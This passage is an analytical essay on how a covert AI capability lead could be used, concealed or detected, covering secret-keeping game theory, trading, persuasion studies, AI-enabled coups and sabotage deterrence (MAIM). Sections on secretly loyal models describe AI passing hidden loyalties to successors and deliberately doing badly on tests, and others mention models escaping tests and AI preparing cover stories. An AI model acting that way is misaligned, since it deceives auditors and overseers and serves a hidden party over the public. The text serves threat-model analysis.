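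Using a hidden advantage gives it away only if a rival is watching. *Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players* describes a variant of the game in which the rival has to give something up to observe the informed player's moves. A rival who plays for only one round never finds this worthwhile, so the informed player can use the information freely. A patient rival may check at random moments, and then the informed player again cannot use the information without revealing it. By this reasoning, a hidden lead is safer to use against customers or traders who come and go than against a government that keeps watching for years.

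### When to spend a secret

Every round matters equally in these games, but some of a real holder's opportunities are worth far more than others. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this problem for secret ways into an enemy's computers. In each period, the attacker sees how much is at stake, s, and either uses the secret or waits. The secret's stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work next period if the attacker uses it now. Its persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next period if the attacker waits. The discount factor, w, is the value of a gain next period relative to the same gain today.

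Let V be the value of having a working secret. Using it now brings s and leaves a future worth wSV, while waiting leaves a future worth wPV. The attacker should therefore use it when

s ≥ w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side is the future value that the attacker destroys by acting. V in turn depends on how choosy the attacker is. If the attacker acts only when the stakes reach a threshold T, which happens with probability q, and the average stakes are then G,

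V = qG ÷ [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

Now let a fair die decide the stakes in each period and set w at 0.9. The formula gives these values of V, and the best threshold in each column is the one with the highest value:

| Act when the stakes are at least | S = 0.9, P = 0.9 | S = 0.2, P = 0.9 | S = 0.2, P = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **18.4** | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 4.66 | **4.39** |
| 3 | 15.8 | 4.92 | 4.29 |
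| 4 | 13.2 | **4.95** | 3.91 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 4.58 | 3.16 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 3.39 | 1.92 |

If S equals P, using the secret doesn't make it more likely to be exposed, so the attacker should use it every time. If S is only 0.2, the attacker should wait for stakes of 4 or more, though a threshold of 3 is almost as good. If S stays at 0.2 and P falls to 0.6, the threshold drops to 2, because the secret will probably soon be worthless even if the attacker doesn't use it.

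Persistence corresponds to the lead time, L. If each period is a month, an unused lead lasts ten months on average at P = 0.9 but only two and a half at P = 0.6. A holder whose rivals are close behind should therefore spend its lead early, even on modest opportunities. (A discount of 10% a month is steep, but the thresholds stay the same at 1%.)

Rare but enormous opportunities make waiting more attractive. If the six equally likely stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with S = 0.2 and P = 0.9, the attacker should wait for one of the top two, rather than one of the top three as before.

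Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The worm depended on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone else might have found and fixed, so its persistence was probably low. But its designers had made it stealthy. It damaged the centrifuges with short bursts of speed while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were also high, so under the model it made sense to use the worm early, as the attackers did.

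Their example of acting too soon is China's halt to rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010. China controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports and could probably have kept that power for years, but it used it to free the captain of a fishing boat. Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China so that nobody could threaten them the same way again.

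These cases illustrate the model but are a weaker test of it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth and persistence after seeing how each case turned out. The holder of a hidden advantage would have to estimate both in advance.

### Why a state might reveal a secret

A state can also benefit from a secret capability by revealing it to rivals, for example to deter them. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that states are more likely to do this when they could replace the capability and when the adversary would struggle to counter it. States guard a capability most closely when they cannot replace it and an adversary could easily neutralise it.

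Long set out the theory in an International Security interview, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In a major war, a state uses whatever secret capabilities it has. In a crisis, revealing one may make the adversary back down, but the adversary can then fix the weakness and renew the confrontation two years later, unless the state has secured a lasting gain. Revealing a capability is most useful in long peacetime competition, because it can change what the adversary builds.

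Green and Long's main case is the American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept this ability secret, because it gave a warning of war that little else could provide and the Soviets seemed able to counter it. A spy ring in the US Navy revealed it to the Soviets, who built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of the ability, and its admirals discussed it openly in Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets could not easily build quieter submarines. A former official said in one of the interviews that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly effective, though it is hard to separate its influence from the other pressures on the late Soviet Union.

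A state can sometimes show what a capability does while hiding how it works. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real while feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) recommends such partial disclosure and warns that a weapon kept completely secret may perform poorly in battle because nobody has practised with it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* notes that partial disclosure may also provoke competitors into spending money on defences against something they only half understand.

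AI companies already disclose part of their work, whatever their motives. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts and METR's study of Anthropic both showed progress without revealing the methods behind it.

How easily rivals can counter an AI lead depends on where the lead comes from. Rivals need years to match a lead in chips, so the holder gives up little by revealing it and may discourage them from trying. A lead that comes from one clever training method is much easier to lose, since even a hint that the method exists could show rivals where to look. Green and Long's theory therefore predicts that companies will publicise their data centres and hide their algorithms.

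### What is different about AI

The most important difference from Ultra is that an AI lead can grow while nobody outside sees it in use. Ultra helped the Allies only when they acted on it, and the enemy could observe most of those actions. A company that uses a hidden model for research acts only inside its own data centres, so it gains from the model without doing anything rivals can observe.

Waiting also becomes more attractive in Axelrod and Iliev's model if the lead, and everything the holder could win with it, grows by a fixed percentage each period for as long as the lead survives. With S = 0.2 and w = P = 0.9, growth of 20% a period raises the best threshold from 4 to 5. Above about 23%, waiting one more period is worth more than any action now, so the holder should do nothing visible until growth slows. At P = 0.6, growth would have to exceed 85% for the same to be true.

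In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a 35-month lead over DeepCent in August 2027. If research multipliers stayed constant, that lead would grow by 43% in the first month, 30% in the second and 23% in the third. If its value grew in proportion to its length, OpenBrain should hide the lead for about two months and then start looking for opportunities to use it. Proportional growth is a large assumption, since a lead twice as long might be worth ten times as much or hardly any more.

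A capable AI could also help its holder conceal it, which a broken cipher could not do for the Allies. It could look for opportunities that have a plausible innocent explanation, prepare the cover story, and estimate what a rival could infer from public information. This would raise S. In the model, raising S from 0.2 to 0.7 while w and P stay at 0.9 lowers the best threshold from 4 to 2 and roughly doubles the value of the secret. Better concealment therefore favours acting sooner and more often, whereas growth favours patience. The balance probably changes over time, because progress that enlarges the lead also makes the AI better at hiding it.

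AI might not raise S so much. A holder cannot easily test a deception on the people it is meant to fool, and the unreleased models of 2026 were exposed more than once when they broke out of tests. Rivals will also have AI, which may be weaker but could check thousands of trades, patents or network intrusions for patterns that a human investigator would miss.

Aumann and Maschler also assume that one side's gain is always the other's loss. But two states that both want to avoid a war or a loss of control over AI share an interest, and each might be safer if the other knew more. The best strategy for hiding a cipher from a wartime enemy could therefore leave both states worse off.

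## What a hidden lead could be used for

How quickly outsiders discover a hidden lead depends on how the holder uses it. The holder can use a hidden model to do research for months without detection, but it can't arm a fleet of drones unnoticed.

### Work that never leaves the company

The least visible use is building better AI, which happens entirely on the holder's own chips and extends the lead. By October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though nobody has worked out how much of that came from AI. The faster the holder's research goes, the sooner it will run out of improvements to find. *AI 2027* describes a field that ordinary researchers would exhaust in five to ten years. A company doing research 100 times as fast would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days, and its rivals could then start to catch up. A better model is also of little use until the holder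 applies it to something else.

A hidden model could advise its owners on a merger, a lawsuit or a treaty. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) calculate that a system thinking ten times as fast as a person, around the clock, would do 30 days of human thinking in a day. A negotiator who adjourned the talks for a day could return with a month's work done, and to the other side they would just seem well prepared.

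Some evidence suggests that having a stronger model already gives an advantage in bargaining. In December 2025 Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace in which its Claude models bought and sold goods for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The experiment was partly meant to test whether stronger models would have an advantage. They got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not know they were getting worse deals, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. These were small sales between colleagues, so they are weak evidence about treaties.

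In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told AI negotiators what the other side wanted. The models understood this early and accurately, but they did not reliably get better deals, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. This is compatible with the Project Deal result, because Project Deal compared strong models with weak ones, while this study gave one side extra information. Still, a model can understand an opponent well and bargain badly. A holder would also find it hard to check strategic advice, since the results may take years to arrive and have many other causes.

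Intelligence work leaves few traces if the holder of the lead only analyses information it already has. States would probably gain most from this, because they collect far more than a company can. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit. Collecting new secrets is riskier. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI can break into a real company's systems, but also that the victim may notice.

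### Making money in the markets

Financial trading looks like an ideal use for a hidden lead, because it needs no product or customers. The best precedent is the Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies. It averaged returns of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020). A former co-chief executive reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades.

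If every win and loss were the same size, that edge would earn 1.5 cents for each dollar staked. An outsider who saw one winning trade would learn almost nothing, since a win is only 1.015 times as likely with the edge as without it. Someone who initially put the chance of such an edge at 1 in 1,000 would need the results of about 60,000 trades, on average, to find it more likely than not.

Medallion's annual returns revealed much more than its individual trades did. Competitors knew the fund had an edge but could not copy its methods. Renaissance protected those methods partly by paying people to stay. Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* reported that employees had a quarter of their pay invested in the fund for four years, and that the firm sued when two researchers left for a rival in 2003. Medallion shows that a firm can keep a method secret for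 decades after its competitors learn that it works.

The fund also shows how quickly a trading edge shrinks as more money is traded on it. Suppose a model correctly values a share at 1% more than its price, and every $1 million bought raises the price by 0.1%. If the buyer pays the final price for the whole order, the profit is $9,000 on a $1 million purchase, $25,000 on $5 million, and nothing on $10 million. Renaissance found early on that too much money destroyed its returns. It stopped taking new money from outsiders in 1993 and, by 2016, was capping the fund at $9 billion to $10 billion and paying out profits every six months.

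A $10 billion fund that earned 66% a year and could reinvest everything would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. If the fund were capped at $10 billion, it would earn $6.6 billion a year, or $66 billion over the decade. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, one year's profit would buy about 170 megawatts of data centre. That would be useful to a secret project but small beside what the largest companies spend openly. A superhuman system might find edges in many more markets, but we cannot tell how many from Medallion's record, because that fund ran on human research and conventional statistics.

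Insider trading law is another limit. In the United States, people generally may not trade on important non-public information if doing so breaches a duty of trust, but they may trade on a better forecast made from public data. An employee who bought chipmakers' shares because he knew about his company's concealed model could well be breaking the law, as could a listed company that bought back its own shares while hiding the model from the sellers.

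### Changing people's minds

The strongest evidence that AI can outdo experts at something politically useful comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026 by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. The researchers ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

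AI moved people about 13 points towards the position it argued for. Ordinary online workers moved them 4.7 points, and the winners of a persuasion tournament 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters who returned for eight more hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them reached 9.7. Professional canvassers, tested in a separate experiment, moved people 6.9 points.

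The final experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control group, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

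Models available to the public did all of this. If speed and volume explain most of the effect, a hidden model might not be much more persuasive, because public models already have both. Its holder would then need a different advantage, such as knowing which arguments work on a particular minister, and the experiments did not test that.

The effect also fades. When the team contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A holder would therefore have to keep talking to people to maintain the effect, and most people will not volunteer for repeated 14-minute arguments with a stranger.

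A company with a popular chatbot already has that audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for. But anyone can test a public model for this bias by asking it to argue both sides. A separate campaign through fake accounts would be harder to trace to whoever ran it. Even people who discovered the campaign might not suspect a hidden lead, because covert influence operations reportedly already use ordinary AI for such conversations.

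### Secret science and weapons

A lab or state with a hidden lead could secretly keep thousands of designs for better batteries or weapons, since each is only a file. The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 suggest that unreleased AI can produce new results, especially where a computer can check every step. But physical designs need laboratories, materials and tests, which involve suppliers and staff who may reveal the work.

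Davidson and colleagues expect AI to make up for some of this with quantity. They think a single project could put more intellectual work into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. This depends on how many AI workers the project can run. They assume that the largest company will have 10^23 operations per second by 2030, and that AI will be as efficient as a human brain, which uses somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17. That would be enough to run between 1 million and 10 billion workers.

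The claim fails at the bottom of that range. A million AI workers running nonstop would do the work of about 5 million people, or 2.5 million years of human work in six months. About 20 million people do research and development worldwide. If one in ten works on weapons, those 2 million people do 20 million years of work in a decade. At the top of the range, the AI workers would do 25 billion years of work in the same six months, but they would still have to wait for the tests.

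Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that building a significant military force is also "slow and visible" today, but they think robots could eventually design and make weapons without human workers who might raise the alarm. The force might not need to be large, because coups often depend on other soldiers staying out of the way. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson and colleagues still consider it riskier and less plausible for a company's chief executive to build an army in secret than to build a large industrial business openly and convert it when the government intervenes.

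### Loyalties hidden in systems that others adopt

A holder could also openly sell governments, banks and armies an AI system that secretly works for the seller. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy, because it appears to serve the institution that runs it while advancing someone else's interests.

A chief executive could order AI systems that do research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, without any human employee needing to know. A covert lead makes this easier, because customers want the best system available and auditors with weaker AI may not detect a loyalty that a stronger AI has hidden. A loyal model could also help hide the lead by deliberately doing badly on tests.

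In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say that people can already train simple versions into open-weight models, and that audits miss them if they examine only a model's answers. They add that one publicly deployed model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People noticed that behaviour, so it is a poor guide to how well a loyalty designed to stay hidden would work.

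Kwon and colleagues, as summarised in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, classify secretly loyal models by how wide a range of situations triggers the loyalty and how freely the model then chooses what to do. A model with a narrow loyalty might perform one fixed action when it sees a certain phrase. Someone trying to take over a government would need a model with a much broader loyalty, since nobody can foresee every situation in which it would have to act. A broad loyalty is probably harder to build and gives auditors more behaviour to examine.

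Protection against tampering helps less when the developer itself does the tampering. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends preventing anyone from secretly altering a model's weights, its training data or the systems that train it. This would stop a foreign spy or a rogue employee, but a chief executive who can authorise the changes and limit who sees the records would be much harder to stop. Buying from several independent suppliers would reduce the damage, unless one supplier is so far ahead that nobody wants the others' products.

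### Using the lead openly

The largest gains come from uses that reveal the lead. Davidson and colleagues estimate that about half of the world's output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. A company whose AI could do most of that work would have an enormous market, but its customers and competitors would learn what the AI could do. An army that used superhuman AI in the field would also reveal its lead, perhaps within the first battle.

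Exposure doesn't necessarily stop the holder. In the United States, a monopoly is legal if the company did not get or keep it by unfair means. Competition lawsuits often take years and new laws can take as long, and the company could become very hard to control in that time. Davidson and colleagues raise the possibility that a company with a monopoly on advanced AI could outgrow the state by legally buying most of a country's resources, though they leave open how plausible this is.

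### The Omega Team

The fullest fictional account of these uses is the opening of *Life 3.0* (2017) by MIT professor Max Tegmark, which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the story, a small group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. Most of their colleagues think they will never succeed.

The Omegas start Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse than they are at programming AI but much faster, and within an hour it has redesigned itself. By that evening it is good enough to earn money. This speed is the least realistic part of the story by present standards, because a single large training run can take months. A team that needed a year instead of a day would have to explain where its computing power was going.

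Prometheus first earns money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs such as transcribing recordings. The Omegas have created thousands of accounts under false names and double their money every eight hours. At that rate, $1,000 would become $1 million in a little over three days. Their earnings soon level off at about $1 million a day, because earning more would attract attention. In 2026 they could earn much less this way, because customers can give many of these jobs directly to a public model. A million dollars a day would also pay for only about 10 megawatts of new data centre capacity a year.

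They decide against the stock market because new rules on derivatives have limited their options and they expect to earn more from their own products. Computer games would be lucrative, but a game has to run on the customer's machine, and Prometheus might use it to escape. They choose films instead, which people can watch without running Prometheus's code. Real developers are less strict. They sell coding agents that act on customers' computers, even though some of their models have already escaped from tests.

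The film business seems likely to expose the Omegas' secret. They make only animation at first, so that nobody asks who the actors are, and claim to buy their series from small studios in places such as Yakutsk that few journalists will visit. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months. People start to suspect advanced AI, but hired spokespeople and real screenwriters, who know nothing about Prometheus, make the cover story believable.

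This would be much harder now. If a new studio released dozens of good series in a month, AI would be one of the first explanations viewers considered, while few would have thought of it first in 2017. That would not by itself prove a covert lead, since the studio could claim to be using public models cleverly. But rival studios would try the same models, get worse results and ask why.

The Omegas spend some of the money on data centres owned by shell companies. The people who run the data centres think they are selling ordinary cloud computing. This part of the scenario is fairly plausible because outsiders still can't tell what the chips in a building are doing, though buying the chips unnoticed would be harder.

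Prometheus then designs better hardware. The Omegas hire scientists at several sites and give them Prometheus's reports, pretending that each came from researchers at another site. Within two years they have the best computers in the world and keep them for Prometheus. Meanwhile, companies they secretly control release new batteries, solar panels and drugs. Two years is very fast for so much physical technology, and the timeline depends on the assumption that Prometheus can skip most of the trial and error. Nobody has shown that AI can do this outside fields where a computer can check the answer.

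Finally, the Omegas use free, high-quality news channels to win people's trust and, after about two years, begin to influence viewers' politics. Some of the scoops are Prometheus' own discoveries, credited to citizen journalists much as the Allies credited Ultra intelligence to an invented agent. Parties that the Omegas support win elections, and an alliance of their companies gradually takes over the work of governments. The persuasion experiments give this part of the scenario some support, because a news channel can repeat its message every day before the effect wears off. But the experiments tested conversations, and a broadcast can't answer each viewer's objections.

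The story also depends on every Omega staying loyal for years and on Prometheus staying under control. According to *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's review of the book, Tegmark himself thinks Prometheus would eventually escape control.

### Does lasting power need an open move?

Arguably, a lead can produce lasting power only through uses that others can see. A holder that never uses its AI outside the server room gains no control over anything outside it. To gain something that rivals can't undo by catching up, it needs money, factories, soldiers or laws, and other people will notice it acquiring them.

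The times in this table are rough judgements for a holder that already has a superhuman system.

| Use | Gain | Trace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building better AI | A longer lead | None outside the company | Months |
| Strategy and negotiation | Better deals and fewer mistakes | Hard to tell from skill or luck | Days to prepare, often years to pay off |
| Intelligence | Knowledge of rivals' plans and weaknesses | None from analysis, but break-ins can be detected | Days to months |
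| Trading | Perhaps billions of dollars a year | Unusual returns | Months |
| Persuasion | Support from voters, donors or officials | Accounts, transcripts and biased answers | Weeks to start, then constant repetition |
| Science and weapons design | New products or weapons | Laboratories, orders and tests | Months for designs, years for production |
| Hidden loyalties | Control over other people's AI | A public product that auditors can examine | Years, since others have to adopt it |
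| Open deployment | Large revenue or military superiority | Everyone sees it | Months for software, years for factories and armies |

The opposing view is that secret uses are enough if they prepare for one final open move. In a scenario by Davidson and colleagues, only a president and a few senior officials can use the best hacking AI while the army replaces soldiers with robots. The president breaks into many military systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. His opponents learn of the plan only when it is nearly complete, so they have hours rather than months to react.

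Such a move has to work the first time. If it depends on five untested steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, it has about a 33% chance overall. Rehearsals would improve the odds but might expose the plan. It also needs systems to take over, and Davidson and colleagues say that current military systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for a coup by hacking. For now, then, secret preparation would probably not be enough. The danger will grow as armies and governments hand more of their work to AI, because the holder of the lead could hack or corrupt more systems in advance. Loyal AI workers could also help a new ruler stay in power by replacing officials who resigned and workers who went on strike.

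But a visible act doesn't always reveal the lead behind it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company could extend a temporary lead by buying more chips or by lobbying for restrictions on its competitors. AI companies already do both, so outsiders would learn very little from seeing it. This may be the most practical way to use a covert lead, because it turns an advantage in methods into a longer-lasting one in chips. But a large new data centre takes more than a year to build, so a company with a six-month lead would have to compete with rivals to buy or rent existing capacity.

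## What rivals do when they suspect a hidden lead

A rival can react to a lead without being sure it exists. A company that hears rumours of a competitor's breakthrough can hire away some of its staff or move its own chips to the same line of research. A state can go further and damage a foreign project. The holder of a lead therefore has to worry about what others believe as well as what they can prove. A state with no lead has the same worry if a rival wrongly thinks it has one.

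### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that threats of sabotage could stop any state from using AI to dominate the others. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

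Katzke and Futerman warn that China would have reason to attack an American superintelligence project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think states that expect such attacks will hold back their own projects. In their view, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival merely believes the project poses an unacceptable risk, either because the state might disarm its rivals or because it might lose control of the system.

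Rivals would start with the mildest measures, such as spying on developers' messages, phones and buildings. Next they might secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim might blame bad luck. Rivals would then turn to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state could protect its chips by putting them deep underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

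A state that can sabotage a dangerous project may still decide against it. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### What the rival has to see

For the threat to work, a rival must find the project, recognise how far it has got, and disable it in time. If each of these has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the rival stops the project 51% of the time. The state running the project also has to expect this, or the threat will not deter it.

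Suppose the state would gain G by finishing the project and would lose C, on top of the project itself, if rivals sabotaged it. If m is the chance that they stop it, racing pays when

(1 − m)G > mC.

At m = 51%, the threat deters the state only if C is nearly as large as G. If the rival's chance of recognising how far the project has got falls from 80% to 20%, m drops to 13%, and C must be almost seven times G.

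A hidden software-only lead would cause such a drop. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that no longer involves people, but satellites can't detect one because they can't show what a data centre's chips are doing. In their example, a company makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of it would fit into a year. A rival that found out three months late would be two and a half years of ordinary progress behind.

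Spies could detect AI progress that satellites miss. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and anyone reading the researchers' messages would probably learn that AI had taken over the work. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) therefore depends on companies being badly protected. If a national project achieved the security that its advocates want, rivals would lose both their view of its progress and their easiest means of sabotage, leaving only the more violent options.

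The threat also gives a state a reason to hide its progress, since rivals attack only what alarms them.

### Objections and replies

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, who has written books on government secrecy and leaks, made the fullest case against relying on observation in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine whose editor-in-chief is Hendrycks. Arnold thinks chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised senior American officials and many AI developers with R1, a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. The officials found out because DeepSeek released the model, and they might have found out much later if it had kept R1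 secret.

Arnold also points out that the two sides can't monitor each other equally well. At least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, often at several sites, but their security is lax. Chinese labs are probably harder to infiltrate, though many of them publish their models. A spy sent to monitor progress looks the same as one sent to steal technology, so more spying could worsen relations.

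In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer Arnold and several other critics, including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligence. Abecassis argued that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Even a few months may be too little time. In the faster case of Eth and Davidson's model, software becomes 32 times better in about four months. A rival whose spies learned of the recursion in the first week could probably respond, but one whose spies took three months would have only a few weeks left to prepare and carry out an attack.

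Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that sabotage barely punishes a state for racing, because the state would also lose its project by giving it up. In the formula above, C is then close to zero, and racing is the better choice unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Abecassis made a similar argument. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals could keep increasing the pressure, that the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, and that threats could at least steer it away from the most dangerous methods. This is a fair answer, but a large C probably requires threats against more than data centres, and such threats carry a greater risk of war.

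Other critics complain that MAIM has no clear threshold for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja name the recursion as one, and add that vague thresholds can work too. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a state could cross the AI threshold without any rival noticing.

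Their broadest reply is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Governments could indeed sabotage each other's projects without having heard of the theory, but this doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter a lab or state that expected to keep its lead hidden. Their case for inspections is stronger. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to let foreigners check that its data centres are harmless, and inspectors could reduce the uncertainty that remains after spying. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do some of this checking without revealing secrets, but Arnold objects that such tools don't exist yet.

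Critics also doubt that governments would understand the stakes in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks, and would do so here as well. They probably would, but someone still has to interpret what the spies bring back. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and found deep uncertainty about the technology. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. The paper also notes that a model given enough computing power to reason can do tasks it fails at with less. A foreign service could therefore steal a model, test it with too little computing power and badly underestimate it.

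### The Chinese project nobody found

In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) recounts this from a New Yorker investigation. When officials asked for evidence, Altman is said to have answered, "I've heard things." He promised proof but never supplied it. Intelligence officials who looked into the claim found no sign of such a project, and one called it a sales pitch. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* adds that he made the claim repeatedly.

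The New Yorker's account relies at least partly on what officials remembered years later, and it can't establish whether Altman believed what he said. The failed search for a Chinese project doesn't prove that there wasn't one. But officials had only Altman's word that it existed, and his company would benefit if they believed him.

They looked for evidence before acting, and only money was at stake. A similar claim would be more dangerous if officials thought they had only weeks to respond. It would also sound more plausible now, because talk of a race with China has become common. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls that story powerful but misleading, since Chinese policy puts long-term development first.

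### How a rare event produces false alarms

Even an honest and competent intelligence service would raise mostly false alarms if hidden leads were rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival has a dangerous hidden lead, and that the service raises the alarm 80% of the time when the lead exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't. A false alarm might occur because, as in Arnold's example, the rival is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service.

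In 1,000 such cases, 20 involve a real lead, and the service catches 16 of them. The other 980 produce 98 false alarms. Only 16 of the 114 alarms are therefore real, or about 14%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

chance of a lead, given an alarm = (0.8 × 0.02) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.14.

Catching every real lead would raise the figure only to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 62%, so the service should put most of its effort into ruling out innocent explanations. (It also misses four real leads in the 1,000 cases, and those could matter more than all the false alarms.)

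A second alarm helps a lot if it is independent of the first:

| Chance of a hidden lead beforehand | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 57% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |

Many signals of a hidden lead aren't independent. A new cloud service would explain both a large chip order and a new power line, and two officials who heard the same rumour from the same executive count as one source.

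A government's initial estimate of the probability of a hidden lead matters just as much. If the 2026 reports of unreleased models lead a foreign government to start at 20% instead of 2%, a single alarm raises its estimate above 50%.

A government might attack even if it knew the alarm was probably false. Suppose an attack always works but causes harm A, while leaving a real lead alone causes harm D. Attacking is then better than doing nothing if the chance of a lead times D is greater than A. If that chance is 14%, D has to be more than about seven times A. Missile strikes on a nuclear power could start a war as disastrous as the lead itself, so a 14% chance would not justify them. Spying or a quiet cyberattack does far less harm, and a government could reasonably order one on a weak suspicion.

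Spying also gives the government time to wait for a second signal, unless it thinks the rival is days from a breakthrough. Arnold describes how fear could then escalate, as each side reasons that the other will attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and that it had better attack first. This could happen even if neither side had a hidden lead.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

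The United States and China could avoid some false alarms by telling each other what their AI can do, but they have not announced any such exchange. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official statements, which describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" but do not mention capabilities. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the governments had not explained which incidents would count or what they would tell each other.

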